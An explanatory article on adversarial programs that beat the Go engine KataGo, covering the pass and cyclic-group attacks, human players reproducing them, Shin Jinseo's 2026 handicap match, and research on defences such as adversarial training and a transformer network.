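Suppose the adversary can threaten a large group that only one reply will save. The adversary wins (+1) if the group dies and loses (−1) if it survives. An ordinary search finds the saving reply, gives it more and more simulations, and values the threat at close to −1. But if KataGo's policy gives the saving reply a probability of only 5%, the group dies in 95% of the modified search's simulations, and the threat is valued at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The adversary will then make the threat, even though the threat would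 fail against an opponent who saw the danger.

The forecast is accurate for a victim that plays straight from its policy, but it underestimates a victim that searches. The team also wrote a version that runs the victim's full search each time the victim is to move in the tree. This takes much more compute. An adversary with 600 visits would need about 2.5 million extra visits per move to simulate a victim with 4,096. The team therefore used the simpler version for training and for most of the tests.

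### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against victims that played without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network, also playing without search. Training took 20.4 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one day of computing on a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip. KataGo's network had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train, so the attack used at most 0.13% as much computation.

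FAR AI, where several of the team worked, describes how the adversary won in *Pass attack*. The adversary takes one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones but passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard in computer Go, every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area scores only if it touches stones of a single colour. The scattered stones therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

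In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and it won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was about to lose by 86 points.

Some readers objected that the adversary exploited a technicality. When people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead and remove them. Under that custom, KataGo would have won. In an online discussion, Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors, accepted that the win was technical but replied that KataGo had trained under the same rules. Its network receives the scoring rules as an input, and no other version was more common in its training games. The team had also turned off the optional settings that make KataGo pass more like people do.

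The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake under the rules it was playing by. But KataGo correctly judged which stones it could capture, so the pass attack is weak evidence that engines lack a concept people have. A little search also defeats the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% when the adversary fully simulated KataGo's search. With 32 visits, KataGo no longer lost.

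The adversary needed little skill to exploit this habit. Playing without search, one KataGo checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to a program that placed stones at random and passed only when passing would win.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves are inside territory surrounded by its statically alive groups. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched engine, which confirms that passing had caused the defeats. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original at 2,048 visits.

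However, the patch created a new weakness. In a standoff called a seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so neither player should move there. The patched engine often has to because it can't pass. Another of the team's adversaries learned to set up sekis and beat the patched engine with them, but it lost to the original engine. A win against the patched engine therefore doesn't show that KataGo itself has a weakness.

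### The cyclic attack

When the team repeated the training against the patched engine, the adversary learned to lead KataGo into building a large cyclic group and then capture the group. This attack also works against the original KataGo, even when KataGo uses search. In all the games below, the adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
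|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 80%. Even the low end would be remarkable, because ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go engine, won all 20 of its games against leading professionals with less than a hundredth as much search as KataGo does at 10 million visits. At that setting, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

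In the last row, KataGo examined more than 16,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary, so the adversary can't be winning by looking further ahead. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help and may have made it slightly worse.

The results are usually lopsided, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists eight of the games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

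Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, which is 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and more than a hundred times that used for the pass attack. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but many required a lot of computation because the victim was searching deeply. An earlier snapshot of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, already had a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits.

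Rings became the main method only about halfway through training. An expert Go player on the team studied games from each stage and found no consistent strategy in the early wins. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was surrounding large groups that had few liberties, using ko fights and single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo often made the fatal mistake of filling one of its last two liberties to keep two groups connected. Some of the captured groups were rings, but most were not. These attacks almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

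From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mostly on rings, and near 500 million it also began to beat KataGo when KataGo used search. The change suggests that KataGo's network misjudges the safety of large groups in more than one way, and that search is less able to correct the error when rings are involved. The adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it built rings.

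### How much search helps

Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo would have needed to find a winning move in ten games that it had lost at 1,600 visits. They took the last position in each game from which it could still have won. With 5,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions, and with 500,000 it did so in eight. The games were against an earlier adversary, which had trained against victims with at most 256 visits.

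The final adversary, which had trained against much deeper search, set traps that took more moves to close. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 moves for the earlier adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and had it search each one for a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

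A search has to look far fewer moves ahead to find a ring's capture than to reach the fifty-move limit in a chess fortress, but Go has many more legal moves per turn. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search may also spend little time on the moves that would save it.

These win rates measure how reliably a program built to induce the error can do so, not how often KataGo makes it in normal play, where cyclic groups are very rare.

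### How one ring forms

FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows a typical game with commentary by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 90%. A strong human player would also have been well ahead.

At move 20 the adversary began to form a square block of four white stones in one quarter of the board. The block was dead by normal standards. The adversary played most of its other moves close to the edge, which left KataGo dominant in the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helped the trap work, because a player who is strong in an area can safely ignore many moves there.

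At move 74 the adversary started to use the dead stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, it surrounded the black stones around them, until Black had an isolated ring with white stones inside and outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought even someone who had been playing for a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could not escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

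KataGo's confidence, usually over 99%, sometimes swings back and forth before it collapses, as it did in another game that FAR AI describes. KataGo played White this time, with 4,096 visits. Its estimated chance of winning was 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250 and above 99% on move 254. The estimate fell below 1% again on move 266, returned to 99% on move 268 and dropped below 1% on move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move.

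An ongoing ko fight may explain the swings. In a ko fight, players make threats elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, and each exchange delays the capture. KataGo's estimate would have fallen sharply when its search reached the capture, then returned to the network's mistaken evaluation when a new threat pushed the capture beyond the search's reach.

The adversary's own estimates were less confident and changed more slowly, but it also made mistakes with rings. Wang and colleagues examined ten games it had lost, and in all ten it had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but gave KataGo time to save it. Some of these errors came from its low-compute search, which assumed that KataGo would not notice the danger. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another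 group. It may have done so without detecting the threat, since most of its moves would have made sense simply for finishing off a won game.

### Beating KataGo and losing to a beginner

The adversaries are poor Go players. Tony Wang, a novice, won both his games against the cyclic adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. He also won both his games against the pass adversary, each by more than 250 points. The cyclic adversary spent a month on the KGS server, where it played over 2,300 games against the public. Its rank settled at around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

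The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent these circular results. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put the adversary's rating about 620 points above KataGo's. KataGo rates about 4500 with only 512 visits, so the adversary would rate above 5100, and no human should ever beat it.

When the adversary played a person, its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it might have done somewhat better with a more accurate model of human play. Wang and colleagues doubt that this would have changed the outcome, because the adversary also does badly against KataGo checkpoints that are very different from those it trained to beat.

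One of those checkpoints comes from early in KataGo's training and is far weaker than the final network. The adversary got worse at beating this checkpoint as it got better at beating the final network. The team's expert concluded that the weak network was probably no better at detecting the traps than the final one. When far ahead, the weak network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. The stronger network wasted fewer moves on defence, so it left more of its groups open to capture.

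Czarnecki and colleagues had earlier suggested that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. The adversary shows that even a very strong engine can be part of a non-transitive cycle. But it is hardly a counterexample to a claim about strong players, since it is a weak player itself. Its results do not mean that Elo ratings are unreliable for comparing KataGo with other strong engines in ordinary play.

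### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

To check whether other engines shared KataGo's weakness, Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero is an open-source Go engine, separate from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. It used up to 40,000 visits per move, and ELF OpenGo used 80,000. At these settings, each engine won most of its games against a version of KataGo that was probably stronger than any human.

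The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). It won these games with the same cyclic attack that it used on KataGo. A player of novice strength should win none. In Tony Wang's comparison with human ratings, a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked professional would have a rating of about 3245 and rank among the best 250 players in the world.

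The adversary had a harder task in these games because its search still expected KataGo's replies. The attack also takes a long time to set up. During that time the victim is usually winning and often has several good moves, so an engine with slightly different preferences may break the ring by accident. A low win rate therefore doesn't show that these engines judge rings better, since the adversary may only have been less able to steer them. Pelrine later beat Leela Zero by carrying out the attack himself, which supports this explanation.

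Tony Wang also pointed to a video in which two strong Chinese engines, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudge positions with cyclic groups. He noted that the video shows only test positions, and that an engine might avoid such positions in a real game.

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all make this error. They all learned by self-play, and they all use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods of points. Either feature could be responsible, as Tony Wang observed. The adversary's wins don't show which one is, because it was trained only to win.

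### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) had independently developed a similar method in *Approximate Exploitability*. They trained programs to find the best response to a fixed opponent in several games, including poker and Go. Their method also used an AlphaZero-style search that takes the opponent's moves from the opponent's own policy.

The researchers first tested the method in games small enough to calculate the best response. Against imperfect strategies in small card games and simplified versions of the board game Scotland Yard, their programs scored between 94.9% and 99.9% of the highest possible score. This suggests that such training can find most of an opponent's weaknesses, at least in small games. In Go, where nobody knows the highest possible score, an adversary that fails may have trained too little.

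In Go, they attacked a faithful reproduction of AlphaZero. They started with a version that looked at one position per move and increased this in stages to 800. Their paper gives the adversary's win rate as around 90%. Wang and colleagues, reading from the paper's graph, put it at 90% without search and 65% with 800 positions per move.

This AlphaZero victim had never played KataGo or a human, so its strength is unclear. Wang and colleagues estimated it from chains of results against other programs. Depending on the chain, the estimate for AlphaZero with 800 visits ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best humans. KataGo with 10 million visits is far stronger than that. Timbers and colleagues give only win rates for Go in their main text and do not explain how AlphaZero lost, so their result is not evidence about cyclic groups.

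Timbers and colleagues did, however, make a comparison that the KataGo attack lacks. They trained two versions of AlphaZero that differed only in how the network learned to estimate the value of a position. The standard version won 23% of the games between the two, but it was harder to exploit. When they trained an adversary against each version, without the gradual increase in search, the adversaries won about 20% of their games against the standard version and about 40% against the other.

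## People against Go engines

A person can carry out the cyclic attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team that built the adversary, studied its games and then used the attack to beat KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked professional, also beat KataGo, in a match that drew far more publicity. Shin played ordinary Go and had a head start, whereas Pelrine could win even after giving KataGo a head start.

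### Pelrine's games

The attack team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, puts Pelrine at 6 dan, which is expert level but well below the top professionals. In ordinary play, a 6 dan player would have practically no chance against KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine used the cyclic method to win more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot on the KGS server, and also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Pelrine had no computer help during the games.

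Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched with 100,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo overtakes the best human players at about 128 visits, so it was using nearly 800 times as many as it needed to surpass them. The adversary program rarely beat Leela Zero, but a person who knows that the aim is to enclose a ring can adjust when the opponent plays differently.

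People had found ways to beat strong Go engines before. Some replayed the key moves from a game that an engine had lost, which fails as soon as the engine plays a different move. Others exploited errors that engines made in one complicated opening sequence or in ladders, until programmers corrected those errors. Tony Wang said his team knew of no earlier method that, without repeating set sequences, consistently beat top programs that used substantial search.

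Other players have since repeated the cyclic attack by hand against more engines. KataGo's author, David Wu, tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (an independent reproduction of AlphaZero) on positions with rings. All three networks misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did.

Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described a similar method on a livestream in August 2026. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese media report, he said that people can beat the best engines by pretending to be stupid. Researchers had used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do the same. They play messy moves, the engine goes along with them, and its position slowly collapses. Ke called this a bug and said winning this way took no real strength. He said it could work even when the engine starts with nine extra stones, and that he would certainly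 have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

These remarks add little evidence. The report includes no game records and uses "AlphaGo" loosely for engines in general. Ke's description closely matches the published research, including the nine stones, so he was probably retelling known results. He also leaves out the ring, though messy play alone does not beat KataGo when it searches, and the adversary's odd opening moves are useful only because they prepare the trap. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so nobody can test whether Ke would have won.

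### Shin Jinseo's match

Shin played KataGo three times in Seoul, on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. He took Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. KataGo received half a point for playing White, which rules out a tie. In an even game White would receive about 7.5 points.

The handicap was two stones in all three games. 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026), a Korean news report, confirms this for the first game, although it describes the match as one in which the handicap is adjusted. Two Chinese news reports, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) and 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), give the same handicap for the second and third games respectively.

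The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. The second game lasted 4 hours 50 minutes and 299 moves by 羊城晚报's count, so KataGo used at most 50 minutes and Shin used about four hours.

Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse about the match in *go lives*. Morse values Shin's head start at about 18.5 points, so the final scores give a rough idea of how many points KataGo gained on Shin during each game.

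| Game | Result | KataGo's gain on Shin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shin resigned | Enough to overturn the head start |
| 2 | Shin won by 4.5 points | About 14 points |
| 3 | Shin won by 11.5 points | About 7 points |

In the first game, KataGo's opening move was so unusual that Shin thought it was playing in a handicap mode. In that mode, KataGo models its opponent as searching less and chooses more aggressive moves to exploit this. According to Morse, the mode was off, but Shin played too defensively, then tried to compensate by starting a fight in the centre, and lost.

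For the second game, Shin had prepared the "flying dagger", a long opening sequence that fills a corner of the board and so left KataGo less space to catch up. Engines once made mistakes in this sequence, but Shin did not need KataGo to make one. Morse says Shin had learned the correct replies from KataGo and memorised them. In the middle of the game KataGo attacked strongly, and Shin said afterwards that he thought he was losing before he found the right move.

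In the third game, Shin avoided large fights and concentrated on territory. Morse thinks Shin deliberately gave up some of his lead to keep the position simple. Starting at move 80, Shin built a large area of influence from the top of the board to the centre and turned it into enough territory to settle the game early.

Morse told Lantz, who had asked, that the cyclic weakness played no part in Shin's wins. Accounts of the games support him. Shin won by protecting an early lead, whereas the adversary usually falls far behind and then captures a huge group. Morse said Shin could have tried the trick but that it would have been "lame". He added that the obvious versions no longer work because KataGo has since trained on such positions.

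### What the handicaps show

Shin, the best player in the world, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones. Pelrine, an amateur, gave an earlier KataGo bot nine stones and won. The KataGo versions and playing conditions were different, so the two handicaps can't be added to conclude that knowing about cyclic groups is worth eleven stones.

Handicap stones also protect an engine much less against the cyclic attack than they do in ordinary play. Morse values a full stone at about 14 points, which would make nine stones worth well over 100. But if KataGo loses a ring of 60 stones, those 60 points go to its opponent and the score changes by 120, so a single capture can erase a head start that would decide any normal game. Extra stones may even make the mistake more likely, if Pelrine is right that KataGo's dominance in the centre helps the trap work.

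Shin's result is a better measure of the gap in ordinary play, and it surprised many people in Go. FineArt, a Chinese engine, plays professionals on the Fox server with the same two-stone handicap. Morse says it wins about 90% of the games, perhaps slightly fewer against the very best players. A 10% chance of winning each game corresponds to a deficit of about 380 Elo points, even with the two stones. With that chance against KataGo, Shin would have won at least two of the three games only about 3% of the time.

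Shin may just have been lucky, but he also had better conditions than players get on Fox, where they have one minute per move and little is at stake. He had hours to think, a large prize to play for and an opening prepared in advance. KataGo played without its handicap mode and could not search during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course from an online Go school, explains that the handicap and the extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance, because people can no longer compete with engines on even terms.

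The scores do not show that Shin would be competitive without the head start. KataGo gained points on him in all three games, including the two it lost. Morse worked out from the third game that Shin might have kept an even game close, but said he did not really believe it. A player with a lead can give up a few points to avoid complications, while a player who starts level has to take more risks. KataGo would also have chosen different moves in an even game.

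### Are these engines superhuman?

After Pelrine's wins, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong argued that there were probably no superhuman Go engines, since strong human players could beat the best ones. An earlier version said that Go had been "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone knows the result of perfect play, which nobody has known for Go on a full board. The author dropped that wording, but the argument about superhuman engines does not depend on it.

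If "superhuman" means that no person can reliably beat the engine, the versions of KataGo that lost to the cyclic-group attack were not superhuman. Pelrine followed the rules, had no computer during play and won more than 90% of his games against a top bot. The attack also works with a nine-stone handicap and against engines that search far more than they need to beat professionals. A human champion who kept losing large groups this way would soon learn to watch for rings.

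One commenter replied that the real opponent was a computer, because a training program had found the strategy with a great deal of computation and Pelrine only carried it out. The commenter compared this to training a program to beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times. The commenter asked whether a person who then used the program's strategy against Carlsen would really be the one beating him. Another commenter pointed out that chess players already study their opponents with engines and would happily use any refutation they found, though Carlsen might well have an answer ready.

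The objection is a good reason not to credit Pelrine alone with discovering the weakness. It is a weaker defense of the engine, because the computation was needed only once, and after that a person could learn the method from game records. Unlike Carlsen, a fixed copy of KataGo cannot change its play in response.

KataGo's record in ordinary games also supports calling it superhuman. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In other positions, KataGo is far ahead of any human, and even Shin accepted a two-stone handicap. Wang and colleagues themselves call KataGo superhuman and treat its failures as evidence that a superhuman system can still make terrible mistakes.

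Morse holds a similar view. He calls KataGo "100% superhuman" but says it makes mistakes, like any Go player, and that people who understand the game can find them without much difficulty. He finds adversarial strategies boring because they exploit only the current version, and the developers can train the next one on the positions it misjudged. Hunting for such mistakes seems as pointless to him as hunting for Shin's.

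That comparison understates the difference between the errors. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested the engine against a program that solves Go endgame puzzles exactly, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches. KataGo therefore plays imperfectly even in small problems, but so do people, and nobody would deny on those grounds that it is superhuman. Its misjudgment of cyclic groups is a different kind of failure because ordinary players judge these groups better than it does.

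Estimates of how close KataGo is to perfection depend on whether the perfect player is assumed to know KataGo's weaknesses. Go players traditionally express the distance from perfect play in handicap stones. A contributor to the forum thread *Code Name* recalls Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, saying that he would be unsure of the result against God with two stones and quite sure of winning with three. Morse thinks that a perfect player would gain at most about 14 points on KataGo, or one stone. He is imagining a player who does not know what KataGo gets wrong, whereas the cyclic adversary has learned this.

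KataGo would almost certainly win an even game against anyone who played it as they would play another person. Pelrine showed that a person could nevertheless beat the undefended versions reliably by playing for a ring. Calling KataGo simply "superhuman" leaves out the second fact, and most of this dispute disappears once the claim includes both.

### What a few games can prove

천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though he started with two handicap stones. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* made the broader claim that on 21 July 2026 he became the first human to defeat KataGo, but he had already beaten it two days earlier, and Pelrine had done so years before.

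One game with a cyclic group, like one composed chess position, is enough to prove that an engine makes a particular mistake. Showing that a person can reliably cause the mistake takes a series of games, so Pelrine's record on KGS is stronger evidence of that than the single nine-stone win.

Shin won two of three games, but three games are too few to estimate his long-run chances well. The 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning each game under the same conditions runs from about 9% to 99%. His wins also don't reveal a specific concept that KataGo lacks. In the second game, people running KataGo at home with more search got different moves at some points, so the 20-second limit may have caused some of its weaker choices.

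Further matches could help distinguish between these explanations. Morse has heard that the sponsors hope to hold one every year, and that next time KataGo may be allowed to use its handicap mode and search during its opponent's turn, with the handicap still at two stones.

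## Three attempts to teach Go engines about cyclic groups

A person who knows about the cyclic attack can stop it by capturing the opponent's stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Those stones have few liberties and no way out. Nobody can explain this to KataGo in words, so researchers have to change either the games its network trains on or the network's design.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: KataGo's own training on positions with cyclic groups, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a network without convolutions. Several of the researchers had also built the original adversary. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the engines already play far better than people, attackers can only make legal moves, and a better defence need not weaken ordinary play,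 since a perfect player would have no weaknesses. But newly trained adversaries beat all three defences, and nearly all of these adversaries used cyclic groups to do it.

### What would count as success

Tseng and colleagues set three standards. An engine is *human-robust* if it makes no losing mistake that a person would avoid. The test is a thought experiment in which a player of ordinary skill takes over from the engine for a few moves, at a moment chosen by an observer who knows what is coming but gives no advice. The engine fails if the player would consistently and deliberately turn a loss into a win. Requiring the player to act deliberately excludes lucky habits, like those of the weak KataGo checkpoint that saved some groups through needless defensive moves.

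*Training-compute robustness* measures how much it costs to develop an attack. For a victim *V*, it is

$$R_p(V) = \min_A \{\, \text{compute to train } A \;:\; A \text{ wins at least } 1-p \text{ of its games against } V \,\}$$

where the adversary *A* may use no more compute per move than *V*. A successful attack gives only an upper limit, because a cheaper one may exist. The team usually states the cost as a share of the compute that went into training the victim. When *p* is 0.5 this share can't exceed 1, since an attacker could always train a second copy of *V*, which would win half its games.

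*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly extra search corrects the engine's mistakes during play. The team's benchmark was the amount of search the engine needs to beat a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. An engine that needs more than this to beat an adversary of novice strength is using search inefficiently. All the defended engines failed this test against their strongest adversaries.

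### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

The KataGo project began its own defence in December 2022, soon after the first attack became public. It started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack instead of from an empty board. As Go players found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, the project added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The network has to use the game results and the moves that the search rates highest to learn which rings are safe, because nobody labels them.

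Two months into the training, David Wu reported in a comment under the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* that the network's policy and value had shifted dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. The original adversary eventually stopped winning, but when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the May 2023 network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the strongest network of December 2023, which had received more than three times as much of this training as the May network. Their new adversary won 65% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. The network needs only about 64 visits to surpass the best humans, roughly a thousandth of the larger number.

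The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer rings that worked against it, so the adversary had to specialise.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to the training games. By May 2024 the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The team then trained the May 2023 adversary against the new network for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network. The adversary learned to build a larger, more oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training.

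KataGo's training probably did not create this weakness. The large-ring adversary also beats the December 2023 network, and at 65,536 visits it wins more often (35%) than the adversary trained against that network. KataGo had apparently misjudged larger rings all along, and learning about the other rings did not correct the error.

### The gift attack

The team also looked for attacks that did not use rings. They took an early snapshot of the original adversary, from before it learned to use rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

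The trick depends on superko, the rule against repeating an earlier board position. Suppose KataGo is White and has one stone in a space that belongs to a dead black group. KataGo adds a second stone beside it, and Black captures both by placing one stone. If KataGo captured that stone in return, the whole board would be the same as it was before KataGo added the second stone. Superko forbids the recapture, so KataGo has to play somewhere else, and Black uses the extra move to make a second eye, which brings the dead group to life.

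*Positional adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's project site, describes one such game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, after which another gift there would save the adversary's group. KataGo made that gift at move 344 but was still ahead. At move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and lost by 10.5 points.

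The gift is a strange mistake because KataGo would gain nothing from it even without superko. KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network has an input marking the moves they forbid. That input may help little here, since the recapture becomes illegal only after the gift.

Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so the training on rings did not cause the weakness. The weakness was also much easier to fix. The attack becomes far less effective above about 1,000 visits, because a search only a few moves deep reveals the danger. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

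### Playing the new attacks by hand

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the undefended KataGo by hand, studied the new adversaries and tried their methods on the December 2023 network, again without computer help during the games. The gift attack worked when KataGo played without search but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. Pelrine could set up the shapes, but KataGo no longer offered the stones. KataGo offers them only if it rates the move highly and doesn't search far enough to see the consequences, and people find it hard to arrange a whole-board position that meets both conditions.

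Pelrine took more than 20 attempts to copy the ring attack with the fixed inner shape against KataGo at 512 visits. In the successful game, Pelrine threatened to cut off a string of stones attached to the ring, with a move that was valuable in itself and also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the string. It could still have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones inside, but it played elsewhere, and Pelrine filled another liberty before it could respond. Pelrine thinks the attack worked because the threat did not seem to be aimed at the ring.

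The large ring was much easier. Pelrine won on the third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, by making the group inside the ring big and giving the surrounding groups plenty of liberties. These wins confirm that a person can exploit the remaining errors, but each was a single success after several failures, so they don't show that Pelrine could beat the defended engine as reliably as he beat the bot on KGS.

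### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to wait for someone to find a new attack before they could train against it. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by training the engine and an adversary in turn, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the engine until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. The engine played 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. They then trained the adversary against the improved engine.

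With 256 visits, each new version of the engine soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it could still beat earlier adversaries. It rarely reached 100%, though, even against an adversary that played terribly apart from its one trick. With only 4 visits, it still lost often.

Every adversary in the series used rings, but they changed the details:

- In the first round, the adversary built a small living group inside the ring and led the engine to give the ring an eye.
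- In the second round, it made the inside group very large.
- In rounds four to six, it first surrounded territory of its own, then let the engine invade and complete the ring around part of it.
- In rounds seven and eight, the inside group included one or more ko fights.
- In the ninth round, it settled on a small diamond of stones, which the engine surrounded with a square.

The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final engine at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also beat every earlier version, so the small diamond, like the large ring, was probably a weakness from the beginning.

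A failed attack is weak evidence that an engine is safe. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary had little success once the engine used 16 visits or more, but the ninth adversary later beat the engine versions from those rounds too. The team had trained some of the unsuccessful adversaries only briefly, and those adversaries may have spent that time refining a poor strategy.

The team also wanted to know how the final engine would do against someone who had not taken part in the earlier rounds. They trained a fresh adversary from the same early snapshot as the gift attack, without using any of the intermediate engines. It found rings again, of a kind that includes several bamboo joints:

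```
X . X
X . X
```

A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection between two pairs of stones. If the opponent plays on one of the two points between them, the owner connects by playing on the other. *Iterated adversarial training*, another of FAR AI's pages, describes a game in which the first joint appeared at move 24 and a large ring had formed by move 102. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split one of the joints. The engine connects it, which uses up a liberty, and loses the entire ring on the next move. It could instead have captured one of the many adversary stones that had only one liberty left.

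This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another, trained from the finished cyclic adversary, won 91% and 5% at the same visit counts. It passes for its first few moves, which partly exploits a setting that stops KataGo from passing in reply and winning immediately. The nine rounds therefore protected the engine against these two attacks when it searched deeply, but not against the ninth adversary.

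The games against adversaries also reduced the engine's ordinary playing strength. At 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network wins about two thirds of its games against the final engine, a difference of 107 Elo points. The final engine is still far above human level. The team had also turned off several of KataGo's usual training features for simplicity, so those games may not account for the whole loss.

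### A network without convolutions

Every engine the original adversary had beaten used a convolutional network, in which information about one side of a large ring has to pass through many layers to reach the other. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, every part of the input can draw on every other part within a single layer. FAR AI's *Beyond the Board* explains that the team hoped this would help with rings too large for a convolutional network to take in at once.

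They built a vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two squares of points, and trained it entirely on games it played against itself. The finished network had 16 layers. They estimated its rating at 3863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record, and at 3974 with 65,536. According to *Vision transformer*, a FAR AI page with the game records, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other to Ryan Li in the flying dagger opening, which had also caused problems for early versions of KataGo.

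The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against this engine at 512 visits, although it had never trained against a transformer. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the engine by hand at that visit count and found this attack the easiest of the new ones to carry out.

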